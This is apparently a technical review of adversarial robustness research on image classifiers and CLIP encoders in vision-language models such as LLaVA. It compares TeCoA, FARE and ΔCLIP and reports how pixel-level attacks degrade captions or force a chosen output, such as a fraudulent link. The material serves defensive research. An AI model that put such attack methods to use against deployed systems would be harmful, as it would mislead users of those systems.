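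### A study of 36 models under black-box attacks

The CIFAR-10 scaling law and the AdvXL runs both suggest that more data helps at least as much as a larger model. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, seem to have found the opposite. They tested 36 vision models, trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion images, and measured the attack success rate, the share of correctly classified images that a model misclassifies after the attack. Tenfold more training data was associated with a rate 3.2 percentage points lower on average, and tenfold more parameters with a rate 13.4 points lower.

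Zimmerli and colleagues, however, altered the images without access to the model's gradients and with no limit on the size of the change. They used random perturbations, two types of geometric masks over the picture, and added objects. They also used two existing test sets, one of blurred, noisy and otherwise corrupted photographs and one of drawings and other artistic versions. People can usually still recognize the object. Unlike PGD and AutoAttack, these attacks don't search for the worst change to a particular image.

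The models also differed, since most had only ordinary training. Such a model can do well against masks and noise and still have almost no robustness to AutoAttack at 4/255. The study therefore measures how well ordinary training on more data protects a model against visible disturbances that were not designed to fool it. It doesn't show what more data would add to adversarial training.

The slopes for model size and dataset size are hard to separate because the larger models also tended to have more training data (correlation 0.59), so each simple fit includes part of the other's effect. The 36 models also differ in architecture, training method and how carefully people chose the images. DINOv2-G, which learned without labels from a carefully selected dataset, had the lowest attack success rate, at 10.3%. Two models trained on about 155 times as many web images nearly matched it, and most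 CLIP models were less robust than their dataset sizes would suggest. But among CLIP models with the same architecture, those trained on more data were almost always more robust.

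## Adversarially pretraining CLIP compared with fine-tuning it

Unlike AdvXL's finished classifiers, CLIP can perform zero-shot classification, and many vision-language models use its image encoder to describe images or answer questions about them. But attacks at 4/255 reduce ordinary CLIP's zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet to 0%.

Developers can make CLIP more robust by briefly fine-tuning its existing image encoder on attacked images, or by training a new encoder on attacked images from the start. Training from the start takes hundreds of times as much adversarial training compute, but has so far produced much more robust models.

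### TeCoA and FARE

Mao and colleagues proposed the fine-tuning method TeCoA in 2023. It starts from CLIP's zero-shot classifier for ImageNet and adversarially trains the image encoder with ordinary cross-entropy:

$$L_{\text{TeCoA}}=-\log\frac{e^{\cos(\phi(z),\,\psi(t_y))}}{\sum_{k}e^{\cos(\phi(z),\,\psi(t_k))}}$$

Here φ is the image encoder, ψ is the frozen text encoder, z is the attacked image, tₖ is the phrase that names class k, and y is the correct class. The loss resembles AdvXL's contrastive loss but uses 1,000 fixed class phrases instead of the captions in a batch.

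Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, point out two weaknesses in this loss. It depends only on how images match those 1,000 phrases, so training can badly distort how images match any other text, such as the name of a car model. Cosine similarity also ignores the length of a vector, so training can change the lengths arbitrarily. This does no harm in zero-shot classification, but a vision-language model also uses the length.

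Their own method, FARE, uses no text at all:

$$L_{\text{FARE}}=\max_{\|z-x\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\big\|\phi(z)-\phi_{\text{org}}(x)\big\|_2^2$$

The original CLIP encoder, φ_org, stays frozen and supplies a target vector for each clean image x. The attack alters the image to move the new encoder's vector as far as possible from this target, and training moves the vector back toward it. A low loss also keeps the new encoder's vectors for clean images close to the original encoder's, because the clean image is one of the images the attack is allowed to use.

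Schlarmann and colleagues proved that this protects zero-shot classification with any text t:

$$\big|\cos(\phi(x),\psi(t))-\cos(\phi_{\text{org}}(x),\psi(t))\big|\le\frac{2}{\|\phi_{\text{org}}(x)\|_2}\,\big\|\phi(x)-\phi_{\text{org}}(x)\big\|_2$$

For example, if an image's original vector has length 10 and fine-tuning moves it by 0.5, its similarity to any phrase changes by at most 0.1. A developer can therefore put a FARE encoder into an existing vision-language model without retraining the rest.

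FARE can train on any images, with or without labels, but Schlarmann and colleagues used ImageNet so that they could compare it with TeCoA. They also trained their own TeCoA models, because Mao and colleagues had trained only a small ViT-B/32 at 1/255. Unless stated otherwise, the encoders compared below are ViT-L/14 models trained for two epochs with PGD-10 at 4/255. Schlarmann and colleagues used ten attack steps because they thought such a short run might need stronger attacks.

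Two epochs with 11 passes per image come to about 28 million passes. CLIP's original training processed 12.8 billion images, so the fine-tuning adds only about 0.2% to the training compute.

Schlarmann and colleagues' choice of learning rate may also help explain why CLIP weights were such a poor starting point for ImageNet classifiers. In a test of FARE on a ViT-B/32, a rate ten times higher raised robust accuracy on ImageNet from 14.8% to 20.2% but lowered average clean accuracy on other datasets from 48.6% to 44.4%. They chose the lower rate. The result fits the suspicion that large updates erase some of what CLIP has learned.

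### Training ΔCLIP

In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang and colleagues trained ΔCLIP's ViT-H/14 image encoder from the start on attacked web images from the DataComp-1B dataset. They trained it in three stages and, like AdvXL, used a contrastive loss with a frozen text encoder. The compute column uses the same formula as the AdvXL totals and covers only the image encoder.

| Stage | Samples | Pixels per side | Attack | Limit | Compute (10¹⁰ GFLOPs) |
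|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.12 billion | 112 | PGD-2 | 4/255 | 62 |
| 2 | 512 million | 224 | PGD-3 | 4/255 | 34 |
| 3 | 128 million | 336 | PGD-4 | 8/255 | 25 |

The last two stages process 11% of the samples but take nearly half the compute. AdvXL's ViT-g used only 9% of its compute after pretraining.

Wang and colleagues also changed the captions, using the original web captions for half and machine-written ones from Recap-DataComp-1B, a recaptioned version of the dataset, for the other half. They added the captioning loss from CoCa, an earlier model, which trains the model to generate each caption word by word as well as match it to its image. They report that this loss improved clean performance and robustness in early experiments, but give no figures.

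The whole run took about a week on a TPU v4-512 pod, a large cluster of Google's AI chips. It used an estimated 121 × 10¹⁰ GFLOPs, nearly twice as many as AdvXL's ViT-g and more than 500 times as many as a FARE run. However, the original CLIP's image encoder took about 100 × 10¹⁰ GFLOPs to train by the same count. Fine-tuning takes little compute because that training is already done and anyone can download the result. A group starting with no pretrained models would save much less compute by choosing FARE, although ΔCLIP also needed an ordinary training run for its text encoder.

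### Zero-shot accuracy at 4/255

Wang and colleagues compared the three models using two of AutoAttack's gradient-based attacks, with 100 steps each, on 1,000 images per dataset. The table gives clean and robust accuracy (%) on some of the datasets.

| Dataset | TeCoA, clean | FARE, clean | ΔCLIP, clean | TeCoA, robust | FARE, robust | ΔCLIP, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 74.9 | 70.8 | 74.8 | 42.5 | 35.4 | 60.0 |
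| Stanford Cars | 37.8 | 63.8 | 91.7 | 8.5 | 12.7 | 88.0 |
| Flowers | 38.4 | 58.0 | 77.0 | 12.4 | 12.2 | 66.8 |
| Aircraft | 11.8 | 22.0 | 40.3 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 30.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 78.4 | 76.3 | 95.1 | 29.7 | 27.2 | 68.0 |
| Caltech101 | 78.4 | 84.7 | 85.1 | 61.0 | 64.0 | 80.4 |
| EuroSAT | 22.5 | 18.2 | 37.8 | 6.5 | 11.1 | 5.0 |

On ImageNet, ΔCLIP beat TeCoA by 17.5 points, even though TeCoA trained on ImageNet's labels and ΔCLIP did not. AdvXL's ViT-H is more robust than ΔCLIP on ImageNet, at 69.8%, but it also trained on those labels.

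The largest difference was on Stanford Cars, a dataset for identifying the make and model of cars. ΔCLIP kept 96% of its clean accuracy under attack there, compared with 80% on ImageNet.

EuroSAT, a set of satellite images showing ten kinds of land, is the clear exception. A model that always gave the same answer would score about 10% on it. None of the three models has useful robustness there, and ΔCLIP does worst. ΔCLIP's clean accuracy is also only 37.8%, far below ordinary CLIP's 61.4%. An ordinary CLIP model trained on LAION-400M reached 62.3%, so a model can learn the task from web images. Adversarial training is the more likely cause of ΔCLIP's low clean accuracy, perhaps because fields and forests differ mainly in fine texture, which small pixel changes easily disturb.

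### Does fine-tuning overfit to ImageNet?

Wang and colleagues suggest that TeCoA and FARE overfit severely to ImageNet because its images are not varied enough, but they did not test this explanation separately.

There is fairly good evidence that TeCoA seems to make CLIP specialize in its training classes. A version trained at 2/255 raised CLIP's clean accuracy on ImageNet from 75.5% to 80.1% but lowered it on Stanford Cars from 77.9% to 50.2%. This explanation fits FARE less well, because FARE lost some clean accuracy on ImageNet too.

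Waseda, Sugawara and Echizen (2025), in *Quality Text, Robust Vision*, ran a more controlled comparison. They fine-tuned the same CLIP ViT-B/16 on the same ImageNet images and changed only the training objective. Their own method adds a contrastive loss to FARE's loss. The contrastive loss uses detailed captions of about 50 words that a vision-language model wrote for the images. The table gives robust accuracy (%) under AutoAttack at 4/255.

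| Training objective | ImageNet | Average of 16 other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Class labels (TeCoA) | 32.8 | 21.8 |
| No text (FARE) | 20.0 | 22.4 |
| FARE plus class labels | 26.9 | 23.3 |
| FARE plus captions | 19.6 | 25.8 |

Class labels helped most on ImageNet and captions helped most on the other datasets, so the choice of text affects how widely the robustness applies. Removing the adjectives and adverbs from the captions lowered the average on those datasets from 25.8% to 24.3%. Waseda and colleagues think this is because words for colour, shape and size also apply to classes the model has not trained on.

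Captions brought no clear gain for the larger ViT-L/14, the size that most vision-language models use. The caption method averaged 24.7% robust accuracy on 12 other datasets, compared with 25.5% for FARE. Without one two-class dataset of tissue images, the caption method leads by 0.8 points. On Stanford Cars, both methods reached 11.8%, so better text alone cannot explain ΔCLIP's 88.0%.

TeCoA is also weak when trained on data other than ImageNet. In *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained several methods on COCO, a dataset of photographs with human captions. At 4/255, average robust accuracy on 11 other datasets was 16.5% for TeCoA, 21.6% for FARE and 23.0% for their own method, DAFT. DAFT combines FARE's loss with one that compares each attacked image with its own caption and the most similar wrong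 caption in the batch. When they used the least similar wrong caption instead, training had almost no effect, and robust accuracy at 2/255 was 0.2%. DAFT reached only 7.1% on Stanford Cars at 4/255, so recent improvements in fine-tuning have closed very little of the gap to ΔCLIP.

That gap still has several possible causes. ΔCLIP has about twice as many parameters as the fine-tuned encoders, processes images at 336 pixels instead of 224, and was trained in its last stage against attacks twice as large as those in the test. It also had different training images and captions, and far more adversarial training. To separate these factors, a researcher could run FARE on DataComp-1B for as long as ΔCLIP trained, starting from a CLIP model of the same size, but none of these groups did. The comparison shows that large-scale adversarial pretraining works much better than two epochs of fine-tuning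 on ImageNet, but it doesn't show that starting from CLIP is a mistake.

### Robust encoders in vision-language models

LLaVA, the model in most of these experiments, has three parts. CLIP's image encoder turns an image into a list of vectors, a small projection layer converts these into inputs for the language model, and the language model generates the answer. An attacker who can compute gradients through all three can change the pixels to make the correct answer less likely.

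An attacker does not always need access to the target model, because a weakness in a shared encoder can affect every model built on it. Schlarmann and colleagues attacked COCO images at 4/255 using OpenFlamingo, which has the same CLIP encoder as LLaVA but a different language model. They then tested LLaVA on these images using CIDEr, which measures how closely captions match human-written ones. LLaVA scored about 116 on clean images but 25.5 on the attacked ones. With a FARE encoder, it scored 108.8 on the attacked images.

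Wang and colleagues put four encoders into LLaVA and attacked each complete model at 4/255. The COCO and Flickr30k columns show CIDEr scores, and the VQAv2 and TextVQA columns show accuracy in percent. VQAv2 and TextVQA are sets of questions about images, and TextVQA requires reading text in the image.

| Image encoder | COCO | Flickr30k | VQAv2 | TextVQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 4.4 | 2.3 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
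| TeCoA | 41.1 | 22.5 | 31.3 | 10.5 |
| FARE | 52.8 | 30.0 | 30.5 | 10.2 |
| ΔCLIP | 100.1 | 62.2 | 59.6 | 29.8 |

ΔCLIP also cost little on clean images. The COCO score was 120.1, compared with 121.7 for ordinary CLIP and 106.8 for FARE.

*Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) removes two of the confounds in this comparison by retraining FARE at 336 pixels and including an adversarially pretrained ViT-L, the same size as the FARE encoder. It also tests AdvXL models with and without the final adversarial training on ImageNet. The last column is the average CIDEr score on COCO and Flickr30k under a stronger series of attacks at 8/255.

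| Image encoder | COCO, 4/255 | TextVQA, clean | TextVQA, 4/255 | Captions, strong attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP, ViT-L | 12.9 | 42.9 | 6.2 | 1.1 |
| FARE, ViT-L | 67.2 | 31.0 | 15.5 | 13.0 |
| AdvXL, ViT-H | 92.1 | 21.0 | 14.9 | 32.9 |
| AdvXL, ViT-g | 95.5 | 22.6 | 17.3 | 34.4 |
| AdvXL without ImageNet stage, ViT-L | 102.3 | 39.0 | 29.5 | 41.6 |
| AdvXL without ImageNet stage, ViT-H | 109.7 | 42.3 | 32.1 | 44.2 |

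At equal size and resolution, adversarial pretraining beat FARE by 35 points on attacked COCO images. Going from ViT-L to ViT-H added only another 7.5 points. Size and resolution therefore explain little of the advantage in LLaVA, though data and compute still differ. The comparison may also favour AdvXL somewhat, because LLaVA's other parts were trained to work with the AdvXL encoders, while FARE is described as a plug-in replacement and may not have had the same benefit.

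AdvXL needs the ImageNet stage to become a classifier, but that stage makes its encoder less useful in a vision-language model. The ViT-H that had gone through it answered 21.0% of TextVQA questions correctly on clean images, half as many as the ViT-H that had not. Training on ImageNet's labels does nothing to preserve the features needed to read signs. A developer who wants a robust vision-language model should therefore use the encoder from before that stage.

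FARE's disadvantage would have looked smaller in weak tests. At 8/255, the stronger series of attacks lowered its COCO score from 48.6 to 17.9 and the pretrained ViT-L's from 81.0 to 53.1.

### Forcing a chosen answer

Some attackers want a particular output, such as a link to a fraudulent website. Schlarmann and colleagues tried six target texts on 25 images each, with 10,000 attack steps per image. LLaVA with ordinary CLIP produced the target text in all 150 cases, even at 2/255. With TeCoA or FARE encoders trained at 4/255, LLaVA never produced it at 2/255 or 4/255. Brief fine-tuning is enough to stop these targeted attacks at the usual limit, even though it leaves many captions wrong.

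Wang and colleagues raised the limit to 16/255, where the changes are visible. The attack then succeeded in 65% of cases with FARE, 55% with ΔCLIP alone and 27% with TeCoA. TeCoA may have resisted the attack better partly because its captions depend less on the image, which makes them harder to control but also less useful. Even at 4/255, where no attack on these encoders succeeded, TeCoA's captions for the attacked images scored 65, compared with 121 for ΔCLIP.

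Adversarially training the rest of LLaVA as well reduced the success rate at 16/255 to 3%, though with only 60 attacks per model, that is two successes. Some attacked images for these more robust models contained visible parts of the target text.

### Adversarial instruction tuning

In ordinary instruction tuning, developers train a vision-language model on images with questions or requests and good answers. Wang and colleagues made this adversarial:

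$$\min_{\phi}\ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ -\sum_{t}\log p_\phi\big(y_t\mid f(x+\delta),\,y_{<t}\big)$$

φ denotes the weights of the vision-language model, f is the image encoder, and the sum runs over the words or word parts y of the correct answer. The attack changes the image to make each next word less likely, and training makes that word more likely.

With ΔCLIP as the encoder, adversarial training at 8/255 raised VQAv2 accuracy under attacks of that size from 41.1% to 52.4%, but lowered the COCO score on clean images from 120.1 to 108.6. Wang and colleagues report that the same kind of training with ordinary CLIP produced a "completely crashed model", but they give no figures.

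*Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* reports the same pattern. Adversarial instruction tuning on ordinary CLIP lowered the average clean captioning score from 100.3 to 54.8, and scores under the strong attack fell to zero. The same tuning on the adversarially pretrained ViT-L raised question-answering accuracy under that attack from 25.9% to 30.2% and the captioning score from 41.6 to 43.5.

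One plausible reason for the collapse is that an attack on ordinary CLIP can change the image vectors almost completely. If the encoder stays frozen, as it did by default in the 2026 experiments, the language model cannot recover the lost information. Training can then lower the loss mainly by making answers depend less on the image. This explains the crash in Wang and colleagues' training less well, since their recipe also updates the encoder, at one twentieth of the main learning rate.

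The two groups disagree about whether to update a robust encoder at this stage. In the 2026 experiments, updating it lowered the captioning score under the strong attack from 43.5 to 35.1, while Wang and colleagues' models improved when the encoder was updated slowly. The learning rate may explain the difference. A robust encoder may not be necessary, because neither group reports gradually increasing the attack limit, which prevented a similar collapse in Ngnawé and colleagues' classifiers.

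### Extra compute when the model answers

A developer can also use more compute each time the model runs, for example by having it reason at length before answering. In *Get Rich or Die Scaling*, McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) propose that this improves robustness mainly when the model is already fairly robust. They argue that a model can follow an instruction to resist an attack only if it can still interpret the attacked image, and that adversarial training makes this possible. Two of these researchers had also worked on ΔCLIP.

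In one experiment, LLaVA answered questions about the shape, colour or texture of an object while an attack altered the image to force a wrong answer. The prompt could include a true sentence, such as one saying that a round football is on the grass, and an instruction to trust the text over the image if the two conflicted. Repeating the sentence lengthens the prompt, which uses more compute. The table shows the average number of PGD steps the attack needed over 12 combinations of image and question.

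| Model and attack limit | No sentence | Sentence once | Five times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LLaVA, 16/255 | 5.7 | 7.2 | 7.0 |
| LLaVA with FARE, 16/255 | 18.8 | 24.7 | 27.2 |
| Ordinary LLaVA, 64/255 | 6.2 | 7.2 | 7.4 |
| LLaVA with FARE, 64/255 | 6.7 | 8.0 | 9.2 |
| ΔCLIP with adversarial tuning, 64/255 | 25.4 | 50.8 | 63.2 |

At 16/255, the attack never succeeded against the ΔCLIP model within 100 steps. At 64/255, it had to make the football look something like a cube before the model output "Cube". The FARE encoder, which was trained at only 2/255, gained more from the extra text under the smaller attack. This fits the idea that the extra text helps only if the attacked images are not too unlike the training images. But when the attack did defeat a model, it took fewer than 100 steps on average, so the extra text mostly delayed the attack.

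McDonald and colleagues also tested step-by-step reasoning on 200 images that an earlier group had attacked using other models. Reasoning raised accuracy from 38.0% to 44.5% for ordinary LLaVA, from 56.0% to 65.5% with FARE, and from 62.0% to 73.0% for the ΔCLIP model. They count only the last two gains as statistically significant. But the three gains amount to 13, 19 and 22 images, and differences this small are weak evidence that robust models benefit more.

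Larger models did not make up for a lack of robustness. On a harder version of the test with 1,000 possible answers, reasoning raised the accuracy of Llama 3.2 Vision (90 billion parameters) only from 27.0% to 27.5%, and that of Qwen2.5-VL (72 billion) from 13.0% to 18.0%.

The most direct test used a single model, InternVL 3.5 with a 20-billion-parameter language model trained to reason at length. With its original image encoder, thousands of extra reasoning tokens per image added little robustness. After McDonald and colleagues fine-tuned the encoder with FARE's method, the same increase in reasoning improved robustness significantly. Because the language model stayed the same, this is better evidence for their hypothesis than the comparison between different models. It also makes brief fine-tuning useful for large models that are too expensive to pretrain adversarially.

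## Unseen attacks, image resolution and lost accuracy

AdvXL's 71.0% robust accuracy applies to l-infinity attacks at 4/255, the kind it was trained on. A deployed classifier may also face other kinds of attack, and most of its images will be ordinary, unattacked photographs.

### Attacks under l2 and l1 limits

Wang and colleagues also ran AutoAttack with an l2 limit of 2 and with an l1 limit of 75. The table compares their results with those of two models with convolutional stems from Singh and colleagues. Both groups trained their models only against l-infinity changes.

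| Model | Pixels per side | l-infinity (%) | l2 (%) | l1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-L with stem | 224 | 57.7 | 47.0 | 22.2 |
| ConvNeXt-L with stem, same weights | 320 | 59.4 | 56.2 | 33.8 |
| ViT-B with stem | 224 | 54.7 | 56.3 | 32.1 |
| AdvXL ViT-H | 336 | 69.8 | 69.8 | 46.0 |
| AdvXL ViT-g | 336 | 71.0 | 70.4 | 46.7 |

The l1 results are the lowest for every model, probably because an l1 attacker can change a few pixels completely, while the attacks used in training changed each pixel value by at most four brightness levels.

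In Wang and colleagues' comparison, AdvXL's ViT-g leads the best earlier model, a ConvNeXt-L, by 14.2 points against l2 attacks and 12.9 against l1. They attribute this lead to scaling up the model, the data and the training length together. But the ConvNeXt-L had itself gained 9.2 points for l2 and 11.6 for l1 from larger test images alone. The further gain with the ViT-g took five times as many parameters and 40 times as many training samples.

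### A fixed limit at different resolutions

An l2 limit of 2 is a weaker attack on a larger image. Spread evenly over all d values of an image, the change to each value is:

$$\frac{\epsilon_2}{\sqrt{d}},\qquad d=3\times\text{height}\times\text{width}$$

At 224 pixels this is about 1.3 brightness levels, and at 336 pixels about 0.9. Enlarging an attacked 224-pixel image to 336 pixels makes the adversarial pattern cover 2.25 times as many values, so its l2 size is 1.5 times as large and its l1 size 2.25 times as large. To stay within the same limits, the attacker has to weaken the pattern to 67% of its strength for l2 and 44% for l1.

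Singh and colleagues therefore raised the l2 limit in proportion to the side length, which would make it 3 at 336 pixels. With this adjustment, larger images brought only marginal gains in l2 robustness. No limit makes the two resolutions exactly comparable, however, and Singh and colleagues add that the adjusted test may be too strict, because a higher limit also allows larger changes to single pixels. At 336 pixels, the attacker could change nine values from black to white instead of four.

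### How much comes from architecture and scale

Architecture affects l2 and l1 robustness much more than l-infinity robustness. In models trained for 300 epochs, replacing ConvNeXt-T's patch layer with a convolutional stem raised l-infinity accuracy by only 0.9 points, but raised l2 accuracy from 38.0% to 48.4% and l1 accuracy from 14.9% to 24.5%. In a shorter test of stem designs, l2 accuracy was 38.8% with 7-by-7-pixel filters in the first layer and 47.8% with 3-by-3 filters. Singh and colleagues leave open why the stem helps so much.

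ViTs also have an advantage against unseen attacks. After 50 epochs, a plain ViT-B was 4.3 points less robust than a ConvNeXt-B against l-infinity attacks, but 3.6 points more robust against l2 attacks and 9.4 points more robust against l1 attacks. The ViT-B with a stem matches the ConvNeXt-L's best l2 result at 224 pixels, with less than half the parameters. Wang and colleagues left this ViT-B out of their comparison. AdvXL's models are ViTs, so some of their lead over ConvNeXts probably comes from the architecture.

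Training choices that help against one kind of attack can hurt against another. Clean initialization raised ConvNeXt-T's accuracy against l2 attacks by 13.5 points, three times its gain against l-infinity attacks. Heavy augmentation then raised l-infinity accuracy by 4.9 points but lowered l2 accuracy by 4.3.

Nobody has published results for the ViT-B at 336 pixels, or for AdvXL with the adjusted limit of 3, so any estimate of scale's contribution is a guess. If larger images helped the ViT-B as much as they helped the ConvNeXt-L, it would reach about 65% for l2 and 44% for l1, leaving AdvXL ahead by about five and three points respectively. The ViT-B might gain less, since its l2 accuracy is already closer to its clean accuracy of 76.3%. Scale probably helps, but by much less than 14 points. Going from the ViT-H to the ViT-g added only 0.6 points for l2 and 0.7 for l1.

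### Larger images and l-infinity attacks

Singh and colleagues tested eight models trained only at 224 pixels and found that all of them were most robust at 256 or 288. The gains under AutoAttack ranged from 0.2 to 2.2 points, with a median of 1.2. This is unexpected because larger images should help the attacker under an l-infinity limit. An adversarial pattern can be enlarged at full strength without exceeding the limit, and the extra pixels also leave room for finer patterns.

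The table shows their results for a ConvNeXt-B with stem. The first row is clean accuracy, and the others are robust accuracy (%) at different l-infinity limits.

| Limit | 192 pixels | 224 pixels | 256 pixels | 288 pixels | 320 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.1 | 75.9 | 76.9 | 77.7 | 77.2 |
| 2/255 | 64.6 | 66.9 | 67.9 | 68.6 | 68.4 |
| 4/255 | 53.0 | 56.1 | 57.3 | 57.2 | 56.6 |
| 6/255 | 41.0 | 43.8 | 44.4 | 44.5 | 43.0 |
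| 8/255 | 29.5 | 30.4 | 31.0 | 29.8 | 27.9 |

Two effects seem to compete. The network recognizes larger images better even without an attack, possibly because random cropping enlarges objects during training and larger test images restore that familiar size. But the attacker's advantage grows with both the number of pixels and the perturbation limit. At 4/255 the first effect is slightly stronger, but at 8/255 the network loses 2.5 points between 224 and 320 pixels.

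Resolution therefore explains only a small part of AdvXL's 11.4-point l-infinity lead over the Swin-L, perhaps one or two points. The exact share is uncertain because Singh and colleagues changed only the test size, whereas AdvXL's models were also fine-tuned at 336 pixels. A Swin-L with the same extra fine-tuning might gain more. Larger images also take more compute each time the model runs.

### Results on different test images

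The Swin-L's two AutoAttack scores were measured on different test images. Liu and colleagues reported 62.3% on 1,000 random images, while Wang and colleagues' comparison lists 59.6% on RobustBench's fixed set of 5,000.

In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested more models on the same 1,000 images, which lets us check whether those images are unusually easy.

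| Model | 1,000 images (%) | 5,000 images (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Swin-L | 62.3 | 59.6 |
| ConvNeXt-L with stem | 60.5 | 57.7 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 60.1 | 58.5 |
| Swin-B | 57.3 | 56.2 |
| ViT-B with stem | 56.0 | 54.7 |
| XCiT-L | 49.6 | 47.6 |

All six models score higher on the 1,000-image set than on the 5,000-image set, by 1.1 to 2.8 points. A score from 1,000 images has a standard error of about 1.5 points, and models tend to fail on the same difficult images, so a sample with fewer of those images raises every model's score. The Swin-L's clean accuracy is 79.7% on the 1,000 images, 78.9% on the 5,000 and 78.7% on all 50,000, which suggests that the 5,000 are more representative.

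The choice of images can even change the ranking. The ConvNeXt-L with a stem is 0.4 points ahead of the plain version on the smaller set and 0.8 points behind on the larger one. Comparing AdvXL's 71.0% with the Swin-L's 62.3% would give a lead of 8.7 points instead of 11.4.

### The cost in clean accuracy

AdvXL's two largest models each classify 83.9% of unaltered images correctly. Liu and colleagues measured 85.8% for a ViT-L, 86.3% for a Swin-L and 86.6% for a ConvNeXt-L, all with ordinary ImageNet-21K pretraining. These three models have at most half as many parameters as AdvXL's ViT-H and were trained on about 1% as many different images. AdvXL's models make about a fifth more errors on unaltered images than the ConvNeXt-L does.

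A model of AdvXL's size trained normally on a billion images should do better than these three. The best normally trained model in *VanillaBench*, CoCa, reached 91.0% in 2022, but it is larger than the ViT-g. Adversarial training therefore probably lowers AdvXL's accuracy by between three and seven points compared with normal training at the same model size and with the same amount of data.

*VanillaBench* measures this loss of accuracy for 30 robust ImageNet models from RobustBench. On average, their clean accuracy is 8.5 points below that of a normally trained model with the same architecture and 17.9 points below CoCa's. The most accurate of the 30 reaches only 81.5%, but AdvXL is not among them. The 8.5-point average may understate the loss for older networks, because the benchmark compares them with normal models trained with the original recipes, and later recipes gave better results.

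Liu and colleagues trained or collected standard and adversarially trained versions of several architectures. On all 50,000 validation images, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy from 84.3% to 78.1% for a ConvNeXt-L, from 83.4% to 76.8% for a Swin-B and from 75.9% to 66.1% for a ResNet-50.

The accuracy lost to adversarial training has been shrinking. In *VanillaBench*, the average clean accuracy of new robust models rose from 62.6% in 2019 to 77.4% in 2024, while the best normal accuracy rose only from 87.5% to 91.0%. AdvXL continues this trend with 83.9%, but it needed a billion parameters to match an ordinary ConvNeXt-B, which has 89 million and was trained only on ImageNet-1K.

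### Natural changes to the images

Photographs can also differ from the training images without any attacker. Liu and colleagues tested normal and adversarially trained models on seven such datasets. The normal versions were trained only on ImageNet-1K. The table gives accuracy (%), except for ImageNet-C, where the score is 100 minus the error rate relative to AlexNet, an early convolutional network.

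| Test images | ConvNeXt-L, normal | ConvNeXt-L, adversarial | ViT-B, normal | ViT-B, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ObjectNet (odd angles and backgrounds) | 27.1 | 17.7 | 13.2 | 12.7 |
| ImageNet-A (photographs that fool a ResNet-50) | 41.3 | 14.1 | 11.4 | 8.9 |
| ImageNet-V (unusual viewpoints) | 22.0 | 12.8 | 13.3 | 9.4 |
| ImageNet-C (noise, blur, weather) | 55.4 | 40.7 | 34.3 | 36.6 |
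| ImageNet-R (art and cartoons) | 53.5 | 59.4 | 32.8 | 50.7 |
| Stylized-ImageNet (altered textures) | 23.9 | 25.2 | 10.9 | 22.2 |
| ImageNet-Sketch (black-and-white sketches) | 40.1 | 45.1 | 23.7 | 35.7 |

Adversarial training lowered the ConvNeXt-L's accuracy on four datasets and raised it on the three with altered image styles. Liu and colleagues attribute this to robust models relying more on shape and less on texture, which helps them recognize a drawing of a dog but not a dog seen from an unusual angle. Nearly all the architectures they tested were less accurate on average after adversarial training.

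Their ViT-S and ViT-B were exceptions. Liu and colleagues suggest that adversarial images act as extra augmentation for ViTs. However, the normally trained ViT-B was a weak model, with 75.8% clean accuracy. ViT-B averaged 35.8% after normal training and 39.1% after adversarial training across these seven datasets and three closer to ImageNet, but 51.9% with ordinary pretraining on ImageNet-21K.

Additional ordinary data also helped the ConvNeXt-L. The model pretrained on ImageNet-21K beat the adversarially trained version on every dataset except Stylized-ImageNet. AdvXL's web images might therefore offset some of the losses, but Wang and colleagues report no results on these datasets.

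### Agreement with human categories

A robust classifier should keep its answer when an image changes slightly, but this requirement says little about images far from any training photograph. Reznik and colleagues examined such images with four of Liu and colleagues' robust models: a ResNet-101, a ViT-B, a ConvNeXt-L and the Swin-L. They searched the inputs of an image generator for pictures on which two models confidently disagreed, by minimizing:

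$$\mathcal{L}(u)=-\log f_1\big(A\mid x(u)\big)-\log f_2\big(B\mid x(u)\big)$$

Here x(u) is the picture that the generator makes from input u. The loss is low only when the first model gives class A a high probability and the second does the same for class B. A and B came from a set of eight easily distinguished classes, such as lion, race car and container ship. Sixty people then chose between A and B for the resulting 1,008 pictures, with ten judgments per picture.

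Each model's answers matched individual people's answers 48.6% to 51.3% of the time on pictures made to target that model. The majority answer of the other viewers predicted a person's answer 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. Even when all ten viewers agreed, the models did no better than chance.

The experiment's design partly explains these figures. The two models in each comparison always disagree, so every human answer matches exactly one of them, and the average over the four models has to be 50%. One model could still have scored well above the others. In a simulation where people's choices followed one model, that model scored 85% to 88%. None of the four, therefore, comes much closer to human judgment than the rest.

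Reznik and colleagues also tested 17 robust models that they had not used to make the pictures, which avoids this constraint. These models agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Model size, clean accuracy and robust accuracy did not clearly predict which models agreed more with people. The largest model had 198 million parameters, and none was adversarially trained on web-scale data. The researchers did not test any normally trained models, so their results don't show that adversarial training makes agreement worse.

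### Attacks built on robust models

An attacker without access to a model's weights can build adversarial images on another model and hope they transfer. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, found that images built on robust models transfer especially well. They took 36 architectures with ordinary ImageNet weights and adversarially trained a second version of each with the "free" method at 2/255. They then built attacks on four small networks and tested them on eight larger ones, using both versions of each network. The table gives the average accuracy of the attacked models on 2,000 images.

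| Model used to build the attack | Normal target (%) | Robust target (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 32.9 | 48.1 |
| Robust | 26.6 | 13.2 |

Robust targets withstood attacks crafted on normal models better than normal targets did, but attacks crafted on other robust models usually fooled them. Awad and colleagues think this is because robust models learn similar, meaningful features. In an example with an ostrich, the robust network relied on the head, body and legs, while the normal one relied on feather texture and background. An attack on shared features is more likely to work on all the models that use them.

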